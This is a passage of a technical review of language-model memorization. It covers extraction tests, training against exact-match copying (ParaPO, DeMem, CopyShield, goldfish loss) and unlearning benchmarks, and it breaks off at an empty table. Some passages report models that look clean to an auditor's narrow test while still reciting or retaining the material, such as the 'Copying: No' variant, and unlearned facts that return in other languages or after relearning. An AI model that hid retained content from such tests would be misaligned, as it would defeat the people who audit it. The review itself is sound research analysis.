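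That result does not automatically apply to near copies. Allowing five edits also raises the scores of unseen passages, because more continuations count as hits. The tester therefore has to score seen and unseen passages with the same allowance and set a new threshold. For Wikipedia, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues set a threshold this way only for exact copies. The 2.57% for near copies is supported by an informal comparison by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, in which 5,000 newer passages scored close to zero. Predictability is therefore unlikely to explain much of the 2.57%, but the figure's false-positive rate is unknown.

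For books, there is a proper comparison. The researchers paired four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. They scored overlapping 50-token targets throughout each book and took the highest score in the newer book, rounded up to a power of ten, as the threshold. First they had to remove quotations of older texts, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, because the model may well have memorized those. The results for exact copies were:

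| Book in the training data | Newer book | Threshold | Share of book above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none |

For *Killer Instinct*, the old and new books scored nearly the same, so the test gave no real evidence of memorization even though the book was in the training data. With five edits allowed, the threshold rose from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²⁶ for *The Hunger Games* and stayed at 10⁻²⁴ for *We Were Eight Years in Power*. At least for these two books, allowing near copies barely increased the risk of mistaking predictable text for memorized text.

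Thresholds this low can include passages that no tester could realistically obtain. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing, which at a thousand attempts per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractable only if its probability exceeds the threshold and a tester can obtain it in a realistic number of attempts, such as 100,000. By this standard, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable as exact copies and 18.7% if near copies count. The difference is the clearest evidence that exact match misses real leakage, because the comparison with *The Secret of Secrets* has ruled out lucky guesses.

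Without the limit on attempts, the order reverses, with 68.5% for exact copies and only 51.5% for near copies. The true rate for near copies can't be lower, since every exact copy is also within five edits of the target. The program computes exact-copy probabilities precisely but only a beam-search bound for near copies, and that bound misses many very unlikely continuations. The bound works well for finding text that a model might actually leak but poorly for finding faint traces of memorization.

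When edits are allowed, a positive result shows only that the model has memorized some text within five edits of the one under test, possibly a different edition or a slightly altered quotation on a website. Likewise, a text counts as unseen only if the training data contain no near copy of it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues use this to answer researchers such as Morris and colleagues, who consider extraction unreliable evidence because models can complete, word for word, texts that were not in their training data. The experiments behind that claim did not remove near duplicates from the training data, so the models may have memorized those. Leftover duplicates can also hide memorization by raising the threshold. Twelve of the 5,000 newer Wikipedia passages contained older text, and removing them raised the measured rate of exact memorization from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting.

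Testers can't always find a close match. There are no new Fitzgerald novels, for example, so they can only compare *The Great Gatsby* with looser substitutes, such as recent novels by other writers, and should say that they did. Using a looser substitute probably matters little for the typical near copy in the Llama 2 results, because the average probability of 0.086 is about twenty orders of magnitude above the highest threshold for any of the four newer books. However, those thresholds come from a different model and from exact copies.

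The study of commercial models had one comparison book, a novel published in July 2025, but the models failed to continue its opening, so the span count was never run on long output from that book. The study relies instead on length, requiring at least 100 matching words, whereas a metric by Xinyue Liu and colleagues that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues criticize accepts runs of five. Five matching words in a row can easily be a common phrase or a good guess, but 9,070 words of *Harry Potter* are too many to guess.

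## What training against an exact-match metric does to a model

Nobody had trained the models in the previous section to avoid exact copies, yet many of their copies were inexact. Developers sometimes train models to recite less by rewarding outputs that differ from a memorized text or penalizing those that match it. A standard result about reinforcement learning predicts how such training divides probability among exact copies, near copies and everything else, but experiments since 2023 support only part of that prediction.

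### Where the probability goes

In reinforcement learning, a model writes outputs, a program gives each output y a reward r(y), and updates to the weights make outputs with high rewards more likely. Training on the reward alone often leads to gibberish that happens to score well, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's outputs, where π₀(y) is the original probability of an output and π(y) is the new one. Training then maximizes

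average reward − β × KL divergence,

and a larger β keeps the new model closer to the original.

Adding a tiny amount of probability to an output y changes this objective at a rate of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β. If the rate were higher for one output than for another, moving probability from the second to the first would improve the objective. At the optimum the rate is therefore the same for all outputs, and solving for π(y) gives

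π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the original model as a prior belief and exp(r(y)/β) as new evidence. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the formula applies both to rewards from human preferences and to rewards from automatic checks. A string comparison is an automatic check.

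The formula implies that training doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs with the same reward. Suppose the reward is −1 for an exact copy and 0 for everything else. Training then makes the exact copy less likely and multiplies the probabilities of all other outputs by the same factor. Near copies gain the most probability because they were already likely. A near copy that was a hundred times as probable as an unrelated text gains a hundred times as much.

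For the *Gatsby* passage, Cooper and colleagues put the probability of an exact copy at 0.1431 and the probability of any version within five edits, including the exact copy, at 0.716 or more. If training removed the exact copy, the probability of a version within five edits would still be at least (0.716 − 0.1431)/(1 − 0.1431), or about 0.67. Exact match would fall from 14% to zero, but the model would still write the passage almost word for word about two times out of three. This is a prediction from the formula; Cooper and colleagues did not train the model.

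This doesn't require an infinitely strong penalty on exact copies. With a reward of −1 and a β of 0.2, the exact copy falls from one in seven outputs to about one in 890, and the chance of a version within five edits is again about 0.67. With an infinite penalty, the trained model behaves just like a filter that rejects exact copies and resamples from the original model. The KL penalty, which is meant to preserve the original model's abilities, also preserves its ability to produce near copies.

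### Wider penalties

A developer who notices the near copies might penalize them too. But even with a ban on the three versions of the *Gatsby* passage with a combined probability of 0.3579, the model still has at least a 0.56 chance of writing another version within five edits.

Banning everything within five edits removes at least 0.716 of the probability and multiplies the rest by at least 3.5. If versions with six to ten edits had a total probability of 0.01 before training, they would end up at about 0.035 and the ban would have worked well, but a starting probability of 0.1 would become 0.35. The outcome depends on what the original model writes when it doesn't write a near copy. A model that has memorized only the wording of a passage may continue with something unrelated, while one that has also learned the story from summaries and reviews may describe the same events in other words.

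Many developers use a graded reward that falls as similarity to the source rises, such as minus the BLEU score. In the committee sentence, replacing "long" with "lengthy" gives a BLEU of 0.81, so with β again at 0.2, this version gains only a factor of 2.6 relative to the exact copy. The full paraphrase has a BLEU of 0 and gains a factor of 148, as does any unrelated sentence with the same score. A graded reward thus discourages near copies but does not measure whether the new words preserve the original content.

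The formula describes the end point of perfect training on a single prompt. Real training stops earlier, and it changes weights that the model uses for all texts. A near copy shares most of its tokens with the exact copy, so an update that makes the exact copy less likely may well make the near copy less likely too, though only experiments can show by how much.

### A reward for dissimilarity

In *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy*, Kassem (2023) tried reinforcement learning with a graded reward and a β of 0.2, a method later known as DeMem. The experiments used GPT-Neo models with up to 2.7 billion parameters and 15,000 passages from the Pile that such models recite easily. The model received 50 tokens of a passage and wrote the next 50, and its reward was higher the less its output resembled the real continuation. Kassem measured resemblance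 with BLEU or with BERTScore, which compares word embeddings, and preferred BERTScore because it kept the model's text more fluent.

The model earned the reward in different ways as training went on. At first it wrote the same continuation in capitals or in lowercase, which according to Kassem did not reduce the similarity. Then it changed single words or numbers, later several words at once, and eventually replaced whole phrases with similar ones. When training went on too long, it produced question marks or kept repeating one word. This order fits the formula fairly well, because a briefly trained model is still close to the original, as if β were large. But Kassem describes the stages from observation and gives no counts of each kind of change.

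For the largest model, the number of continuations with a BLEU score above 0.75 fell from 1,036 to 321 on a test set of 1,500 passages that were not in the training set. The model had changed more than a few words, and it had learned to deviate from memorized text in general, so the effect extended to passages it had not been trained on. Some memorization remained. After training, the average BLEU was 0.38 with the usual 50-token prompt but 0.55 with a 150-token prompt, so a user who already has more of the text can get more of the rest.

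Kassem wanted the model to turn an address such as "187 bob street" into "12 red street". The change protects whoever lives there, though Kassem calls it a paraphrase. But a continuation that keeps the real address and rewords everything around it can also earn a high reward.

### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, replaced the reward with pairs of texts. They prompted each model with the first 64 tokens of a million web documents and compared its next 32 tokens with the original. They kept the 16,000 passages that the model reproduced most closely, and a larger Llama model paraphrased each of them. Then they trained the model to prefer the paraphrase y to the original x, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues derived in 2023 from the formula above. For each pair, training minimizes

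−log σ(β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x))),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is 0.1.

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the original becomes e²⁰ times less likely and the paraphrase stays the same, the loss falls to 0.13. The model can therefore reach a low loss by making the original less likely, without learning to write the paraphrase. Over a passage of 96 tokens, a factor of e²⁰ lowers each token's probability by only about 19% on average. A token that started at 0.99 would be at 0.80 and still be the most likely choice. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence that the copying has stopped, and one has to look at the outputs.

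For Llama 3.1 8B, Chen and colleagues report these results, in percent:

| Training | Web copying | Book copying | Creative writing | Quotation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Unlearning of the test books | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary training on the paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| ParaPO with random passages | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
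| ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

The web and book columns give the share of continuations with a ROUGE-L above 0.5. The creative-writing column gives the share of 11-word runs in the model's stories, poems and speeches that also occur in the Pile. For quotation recall, the researchers asked the model for the opening of a public-domain book or for a poem by title, and counted the answers with a ROUGE-L above 0.5.

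Most near copies of book passages must have disappeared along with the exact ones, which doesn't fit the simple prediction that near copies replace exact ones. A version within five edits of a 50-token passage has a ROUGE-L of about 0.9 and would still count as copying, yet book copying fell from 15.6% to 1.6%. The effect extended to text the model had not practiced on, since none of the test passages were in the training set. It was much weaker for web text, which the model still copied about one time in five.

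Chen and colleagues also computed the probability the model assigned to 10,000 other web documents before and after training. Most probabilities changed little, but many of the documents with the highest probability, which the model had probably memorized, became clearly less likely. Some of this may happen with any further training, because a text whose probability is already near the maximum can hardly become more likely. But training on random passages reduced book copying only to 12.6%, so the memorized passages in the training pairs mattered. If memorization means that a text has unusually high probability, ParaPO reduced memorization itself to some extent.

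Other results are more consistent with the model disguising its copying. In speeches, the share of 11-word runs that also occur in the Pile fell from 22.3% to 13.7%, while the share of 5-word runs barely moved, from 97.9% to 97.5%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learned to depart from a memorized text only after reproducing a fairly long stretch of it. That is possible, but the 5-word figures are weak evidence for it. Nearly every run of five ordinary words occurs somewhere in a collection as large as the Pile, so this share would be close to 100% for original writing too.

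The book score also relies on ROUGE-L, so a model that retells a page in its own words passes. ParaPO trains on paraphrases like this and does not target copying of plot, events or style.

The model lost nearly all its ability to recall quotations that users asked for by name, which is the clearest sign of a broad change. This is also a drawback, since reciting a famous poem on request is usually desirable. Knowledge, math and reasoning scores fell by three to five points. A second model, Qwen2.5 7B, kept more of its quotation recall (12.5%, down from 31.0%) and mostly kept its abilities, but its web copying fell only from 35.3% to 29.5%.

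### An instruction that switches copying on and off

To keep useful quotations, Chen and colleagues built a variant for Tulu 3 8B, an instruction-following version of Llama 3.1. Each training pair came with the instruction "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No", and the model learned to prefer the original under "Yes" and the paraphrase under "No". Half of the training data was general preference pairs, which helped preserve the model's other abilities.

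The original Tulu model recalled 28.0% of the quotations. With "Copying: Yes", the variant recalled 27.5%, and its copying of web text was 16.1%. With "Copying: No", those figures were 10.5% and 7.6%. The researchers conclude that ParaPO leaves the verbatim memory in the model and teaches the model when to use it. This is true of the variant but doesn't follow for plain ParaPO. Half of the variant's ParaPO pairs rewarded verbatim text, so recall may have survived because training maintained it. Plain ParaPO had no such pairs, and it cut Tulu's recall to 5.5%.

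The variant does show that testing under one instruction can mislead. An auditor who sees only the "No" setting would measure low copying, even though the model recites nearly as well as before once somebody changes one word of the instruction.

Training the model a little further and checking whether the text came back would help show whether plain ParaPO erases the memory or only suppresses it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that further training of GPT-4o raised its recall of books 2.5 to 10.8 times, which suggests that the developer's earlier training had left much of the memory in place.

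### Refusals instead of paraphrases

In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) used the DPO loss to teach a model to refuse. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on five old novels, including *Dracula* and *Moby-Dick*, until it could recite parts of them. Then they built 800 preference pairs. For 200 prompts that quoted a passage from one of the books and 200 questions about the plot, the preferred answer was a refusal and the rejected answer was the output that copied most. For 400 simple factual questions, the preferred answer was correct, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything.

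Copying almost vanished. The average share of a passage that the model reproduced in long matching runs fell from 26.3% to 0.2%, and none of the 36 perfect copies among 200 test passages remained. But 58% of the answers to factual questions became repetitive, a fault that Alshehyari and colleagues call paraphrase loops. They counted an answer as repetitive if fewer than 30% of its four-word runs were unique or if a sentence appeared at least three times. For a Mistral model, only 10 to 14% of answers were repetitive.

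The formula for the optimum doesn't predict such loops, because the original model rarely wrote them and the penalty did not target ordinary answers. They are a side effect of actual training on 800 pairs, which changes weights the model also needs for other tasks. This model would get an almost perfect score on a test that checks only for copied strings.

### Leaving out tokens during training

*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the goldfish loss, which is meant to prevent memorization. Normal training teaches a model to predict every token of a text. The goldfish loss skips about one token in k, often with k = 4. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context for later ones but never learns to predict them. When it later starts to reproduce the text, it has to guess those tokens, and a wrong guess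 usually leads it away from the original.

The program decides whether to skip each token by computing a hash of the 13 tokens before it, so a repeated passage has the same gaps every time, even if it appears on different web pages. If the program skipped tokens at random, a model that saw a passage several times would eventually learn all of it. Two copies with slightly different wording can still have different gaps, which may let the model learn from one copy the tokens skipped in the other.

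Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that gives each learned token a probability of 0.999. After normal training, it recites 256 tokens without error 77% of the time. If training skips every third token and the model predicts those correctly with a probability of 0.95, the chance of a perfect recitation falls to 1%. But if the model returned to the text after each error, it would typically produce a near copy, with only about four of the 85 skipped tokens wrong. This calculation alone therefore can't show that the method prevents near-verbatim leakage.

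In practice, the model mostly did not return to the text. In an extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 100 times on the same 100 Wikipedia articles. With normal training it memorized 84 of them verbatim, and with the goldfish loss none. But much of the content remained. The continuations had a BERTScore of 75%, compared with 97% after normal training and 5% for a model without the extra training. Hans and colleagues conclude that the goldfish model may still leak paraphrases. Retaining the content is desirable for an encyclopedia, since a model should learn the facts, but the goldfish loss would be little help if the articles were medical records.

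A more realistic test used a smaller model, 20 billion tokens of training text and 2,000 articles that each appeared 50 times. With k = 3 or 4, the ROUGE-L scores mostly overlapped with those of a model that had never seen the articles. But an attacker could still tell which articles had been in the training data. At a false positive rate of 0.1% and k = 4, an attack based only on the probability of a text identified 8% of them, compared with 98% after normal training. Judged by that attack alone, the training would have seemed to leave hardly any trace, but a second attack, which also considered how well the text compresses, identified 88.5%.

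Two later studies tested the method on other models. *Democratizing AI* (2025) trained Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters on repeated Wikipedia text and skipped every second token on average. Exact matches fell to about the level for text the models had not seen in these runs. They rose slightly for the largest model, probably because it had memorized some of the skipped tokens in its original training. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on public-domain books and compared continuations of 500 tokens. After 128 repetitions, the normally trained 8-billion-parameter model had a ROUGE-L above 0.95 on most passages, while goldfish models stayed below 0.4. These results make it unlikely that long near copies replaced the exact ones, but neither metric measures whether the content survived.

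### The same story in other words

Copying plot and characters matters in fiction because copyright covers more than the exact words. A US court explained in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930) that otherwise "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of copying using study-guide summaries of 118 novels still under copyright. GPT-4 picked about twenty key events from each summary. The tested model was given the beginning of a story based on one of these events and told to write an original story. A smaller language model then checked which of the book's events appeared in the model's story, and a program searched it for names of the book's characters that weren't in the prompt. A story counted as copying if it had at least five of the events or three of the characters.

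The event count is noisy. When people checked a sample, they agreed with only 68% of the events the smaller model found. The character count was much more reliable, with 93% correct.

MemFree, the filter that blocks copied n-grams, did almost nothing against this kind of copying. For Llama 3 70B, it cut literal copying from 10.5% to 0.6%, but event copying went from 6.9% to 7.2% and character copying from 15.6% to 15.5%. Training had more varied effects:

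| Model | Literal copying | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| after Meta's instruction training | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.0% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| after Mistral's instruction training | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| after open instruction training and DPO | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

Chen and colleagues warn that training can reduce literal copying while increasing non-literal copying. Event copying rose in the two smaller models, Mixtral and Llama 2 13B. Mixtral's increase may be chance, since it amounts to about 12 more stories out of 1,770 and many of the prompts share the same opening. The increase for Llama 2 13B is harder to attribute to chance, but literal copying did not fall in that model. Training also made both models more fluent, and a more coherent story may contain more recognizable events. In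 the largest model, all three kinds of copying fell sharply. The table therefore gives little support to the idea that training turns literal copying into non-literal copying, and none of this training specifically targeted exact matches.

ParaPO tests this more directly. Chen and colleagues ran the same benchmark on Tulu 3 8B before and after ParaPO. Out of 1,770 stories, the number that copied events fell from 36 to 22 (2.03% to 1.24%), and the number that copied characters rose from 104 to 113 (5.88% to 6.38%). The researchers call the impact limited, which seems right, since the drop is statistically borderline and the rise is well within chance. ParaPO neither removed non-literal copying nor noticeably increased it. But Tulu copied literally in only 0.1% of cases before ParaPO, so there was hardly any literal copying that could have become non-literal.

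A method can reduce both kinds of copying if it keeps the model close to one that does not know the book. The KL penalty in the formula for reinforcement learning instead pulls the new model toward the one that memorized the text. He et al. developed a decoding method that ties a large model's word choices to those of a model trained on openly licensed text, and found that it also reduced the copying of events and characters. It gave the best trade-off with fluency among the methods they compared. They tested the copying of events and characters only briefly, and they point out that the benchmark makes little sense for news, where different articles about the same event should share facts.

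## Unlearning that removes a phrasing and leaves the fact

ParaPO trained a model to stop reciting passages but did not require it to forget their content. Unlearning is more ambitious: it aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, called the forget set, such as a patient's records or a retracted study. The reliable method is to train a new model on everything else, called the retain set, but doing so for every deletion request would take far too much compute. Researchers therefore adjust the existing model and then question it to see whether the fact is gone. The result depends heavily on how they word the questions.

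### How the methods work

Ordinary training raises the log probability of the correct answer y to a question. Gradient ascent reverses this on the forget set and lowers log π(y). The logarithm has no lower limit, and halving the answer's probability improves the objective by the same amount whether that probability is 0.5 or one in a billion, so the updates never shrink to zero and eventually damage everything else. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller et al., 2025) applied the method to a small Llama model, which afterwards answered no questions correctly, whether or not they were in the forget set.

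Most developers therefore add a second loss term, which trains the model as usual on the retain set. Gradient ascent plus this term is called gradient difference.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, slows down as it succeeds. It keeps only the half of the DPO loss that concerns the rejected text and minimizes

−(2/β) log σ(−β log(π(y)/π₀(y))).

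Negative preference optimization (NPO) at first pushes the answer's probability down as hard as gradient ascent does. As the answer becomes less likely, the push is multiplied by 2r/(1 + r), where r = (π(y)/π₀(y))^β and π(y) and π₀(y) are the answer's probabilities under the current and original models. With a β of 0.1, the push is about a quarter of its initial strength once the answer is e²⁰ times less likely. SimNPO, a later variant, replaces the comparison with the original model with the answer's average log probability per token.

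Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's internal activations, the vectors that each layer computes for every token and passes to the next layer. It trains the model so that, at one chosen layer, forget-set texts produce activations close to a fixed random vector, while retain-set texts produce the same activations as before. The later layers then receive little usable information from forget-set texts. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know".

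All these methods train on particular texts, so the model can lower the loss by responding to anything those texts have in common, including the phrasing of their questions.

### How TOFU scores forgetting

TOFU, which Maini and colleagues released in 2024, is a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions for each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model's pretraining data can't contain facts about them. Fine-tuning a retain-only model on just the remaining authors also takes little compute, and that model shows what real forgetting would look like.

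One question in TOFU is about the full name of an author born in Kuwait City in 1956. The reference answer is a 22-word sentence that repeats the city, country and date, and only its last three words are the name, "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". A model that replies with just the name gets a ROUGE-L of 0.24, which looks like successful forgetting. A model that writes out the whole sentence but ends it with "Hina Ameen", another TOFU author, gets 0.88. Singh and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with human judgments of 360 answers and found poor agreement, whereas an LLM judge agreed with the humans almost perfectly.

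The same imbalance affects training, because gradient ascent lowers the probability of all 22 words and most of its effect can go into the 19 that are not the name. If the tester then repeats the original question, a model that can no longer produce the usual sentence scores as well as one that has lost the name.

TOFU's main score, forget quality, is more rigorous. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) explain in *Position* that it compares the unlearned model with the retain-only one. For each question, it divides the probability of the correct answer by that of incorrect alternatives, then uses a statistical test to check whether the two models' ratios have the same distribution. But several later studies use TOFU without the retain-only model and count any failure to reproduce the answer as success. This rewards too much suppression, because a model that was never trained on an author can still guess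 part of an answer, while one that refuses everything gets a lower ROUGE-L score. Even forget quality covers only the questions the model was trained to forget.

### One fact in 174 languages

Translating a question changes nearly all its words but not the fact needed to answer it. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) used translation to test how far forgetting spreads. They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2) on TOFU in 27 languages, one language at a time, and made a retain-only counterpart for each of the 81 fine-tuned models. They then unlearned 10% of TOFU's authors in each model's training language and tested the models in up to 174 combinations of language and script.

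Their score is the average probability of the correct answer's tokens, each given the correct tokens before it. From this they calculate residual access:

R = (unlearned − retain-only) / (fine-tuned − retain-only).

If the score is 0.9 after fine-tuning, 0.1 for the retain-only model and 0.3 after unlearning, then R is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so a quarter of the access gained in training remains. An R of 0 means the score matches the retain-only model's, and an R of 1 means unlearning had no effect. A negative R means the correct answer is less likely than for a model that never saw it.

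To compare methods fairly, Skow and colleagues stopped each run as soon as it had removed 95% of the access in the training language. Otherwise a method could seem thorough just because it ran longer and damaged the model. The table gives the share of access removed, which is 1 − R:

| | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed in the training language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
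| Removed with the question translated | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removed with question and answer translated | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

RMU appears to work perfectly in the training language, but it removes 90% of the access in fewer than one in five of the other languages. The effect of gradient difference spreads much further across languages, but its average removal of 110.5% means that it overshoots. It pushes correct answers below the level of the retain-only model in many languages, yet leaves a quarter of the access in the worst one. The worst language for RMU was Russian in 27 of 70 models and English in ten, so it was not always an obscure one.

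These percentages can exaggerate the practical risk. Fine-tuning raised the score by an average of 0.82 in the training language but by only 0.09 when both question and answer were in another language. In the study, a language has sufficient access if its score is at least 0.10 and its gain is at least 0.05, so a large remaining share can correspond to a small probability.

That caveat doesn't apply to the study's example in Hindi, which people write in both Devanagari and Latin letters. The researchers ran unlearning on romanized questions with answers in Devanagari. For a question about the author Kalkidan Abera's main genre, the likelihood of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was romanized, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari. The example doesn't include the retain-only score, but even if that were as high as 0.5, R would still be 0.94.

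A broader test, across 16 runs and 318 facts, also found that unlearning suppressed answers much more when the test questions were in the same script as the training questions. The difference in log probability was 6.05 for SimNPO and 8.26 for RMU, or factors of about 420 and 3,900. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar failure after unlearning in English. The model met the TOFU criterion in English, Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi but not in native-script Hindi.

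Likelihood tests give the model the correct words up to each point, so scores can be high even if the model would never start the answer by itself. Skow and colleagues therefore also had models fine-tuned in six languages write answers freely, and an LLM judge checked which facts they revealed. After unlearning in English only, 55% of the answers across the six languages revealed all the facts. Unlearning in all six reduced this to 14% but raised the share of gibberish from 3% to 17%. Unlearning in a well-chosen set of three languages left 20% of answers revealing all the facts and 13% gibberish.

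COVER chooses which languages to train on by measuring how similarly the model represents harmless sentences in different languages. On new TOFU deletion requests, its choice of three languages left 8 to 27% less access to the deleted information in the untrained languages than an average choice of three did. On real news articles, the improvement was at most about 6%.

### Paraphrases within one language

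Skow and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 reword the English questions in 25 ways, such as changing the word order or switching from active to passive. After unlearning with SimNPO, they compared pairs of paraphrase types on the same questions and counted how often the model gave the correct answer a higher likelihood under each type. Changes to modal verbs, such as "can" or "might", won 67.6% of their comparisons and ranked first for all three models. Rearranged subordinate clauses won 58.8%, and changes of sentence type, such as turning a question into a request, won 58.1%.

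The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Modal-verb questions had already won 77.7% of the time before unlearning, so they were easier for the models from the start. Their lead shrank after unlearning, while the other two types gained about four points each. A win also doesn't measure the size of the difference. In one example, the correct answer was still at 0.827 after unlearning when the question directly requested the name of an author born in Baku, and at 0.621 when the question was reordered, so the fact was accessible with either wording.

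Some changes in wording do have large effects, and the direction can depend on the unlearning method. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) rewrote prompts about Harry Potter and US senators to mention more or fewer closely connected people and things, for example by replacing a pronoun with a character's name. They tested two methods. WHP, named after its first use on Harry Potter, trains the model to continue forget-set prompts with generic text. The other method combines gradient ascent with a KL penalty that protects the retain set. Adding mentions raised recall from 11% to 69% after WHP but lowered it from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. Removing mentions lowered recall from 74% to 12% after WHP but raised it from 37% to 62% after gradient ascent.

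Shah and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent disrupts the stored knowledge, whereas WHP mostly suppresses the output. A simpler explanation is that gradient ascent may have taught the model to fail when it sees names that are common in the forget set, so removing those names would avoid the trigger. The 62% recall favors this explanation, since the model evidently still had many of the facts. Added names may also give hints, so the rewritten prompts were not pure paraphrases.

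### Sentence form brings names back

A little further training, called relearning, can also bring hidden knowledge back. If the new training data contain the answers, the model may just be learning them again, so experiments that use data without the answers give better evidence. Hu and colleagues concluded in 2025 that such data are best at restoring the knowledge when they are about the same topic as the forget set.

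Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in that comparison. The on-topic datasets were larger, so the models trained on them received more updates. Most of the advantage disappeared when the models received the same number of updates and each was scored at its best point. In a Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as passages on the topic.

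They then tested topic and sentence form separately on TOFU. They had a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters unlearn ten authors and tested it on questions about those authors' full names. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about different authors' full names, in the usual form. The second set was more similar to the test questions, with an average similarity of 0.45 compared with 0.23. Similarity here is 1 minus the ratio of the character edit distance to the length of the longer text.

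In one comparison, the model still produced none of the forgotten names after 47 updates on data about the same authors, even though that data contained the names. After 23 updates on name questions about other authors, which did not contain the forgotten names, it produced 80% of them. The same pattern appeared with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. A retain-only model given the same training produced no forgotten names with either dataset, so the names must have survived in the unlearned models. With only ten authors, one name can move the rate by about ten percentage points, but the difference here is much larger.

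Yoon and colleagues attribute the result to gradient ascent suppressing the standard wording around the names more than the names themselves. They measured the model's loss separately on each, and it rose faster on the standard wording as unlearning went on. They then gave the model the question and the answer up to "is", so that only the name was missing. Leakage rose to 0.9 and stayed there throughout unlearning, even when the model no longer answered the plain question. Further training on similar questions presumably brings the names back by teaching the model to write the standard wording again, after which it supplies the name.

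Refusal training was less durable than gradient ascent or NPO. Models trained to say "I don't know" stopped giving the names sooner than models trained with the other two methods, but recovered nearly all of them within a few updates.

The effect extends beyond invented authors. The researchers made a Llama model unlearn Harry Potter trivia, then trained it on questions of the same form about other stories, such as when Frodo's birthday is. This restored much of the forgotten knowledge. Training on passages about Harry Potter restored little, even though the passages contained at least part of the answer to five of the ten test questions.

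In another test, the model unlearned a biochemistry review and then trained on the review's sentences with key terms replaced by unrelated words, as in "Both caravans contain a characteristic basilican motif". After about 24 updates, it answered questions about the review almost as well as before unlearning. This test separates form from topic less cleanly because the altered sentences still contained "ACE", the name of the enzyme in question.

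### Paraphrasing the forget set

If uniform phrasing causes the problem, more varied phrasing should help. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the forget-set questions before unlearning. The question about the author from Kuwait City now began "Someone born in Kuwait City on September 8, 1956". The rewriting lowered the average similarity between the forget set and the relearning questions from 0.45 to 0.22.

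After 50 steps of unlearning on the rewritten set, no names came back during relearning. Supplying the standard answer wording also stopped recovering the names, with leakage at 0.3 after 25 steps and zero after that. This is good evidence that the training had affected the names themselves, because the prompt left only the names for the model to fill in. Unlearning also took fewer steps and did less damage, though the damage was still considerable. ROUGE-L on questions about the other authors was 0.41, compared with 0.10 after unlearning on the original questions.

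However, the relearning questions kept their original form, so they resembled the rewritten forget set less than they resembled the original one. A stricter test would use name questions about other authors in the new, varied forms. The rewriting also covered only English, so the results don't show whether the model would lose the names in Hindi too.

### Scientific claims

Facts from real pretraining data are harder to isolate, because a model may have read them in many places. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tried to remove the claims of individual papers, including some that journals had retracted. They wrote up to eight questions per claim and divided them into two differently worded sets. After unlearning one set, the model should also fail on the other. Exact-match accuracy changed as follows:

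| Model and method | Papers | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims |
|---|---|---|---|
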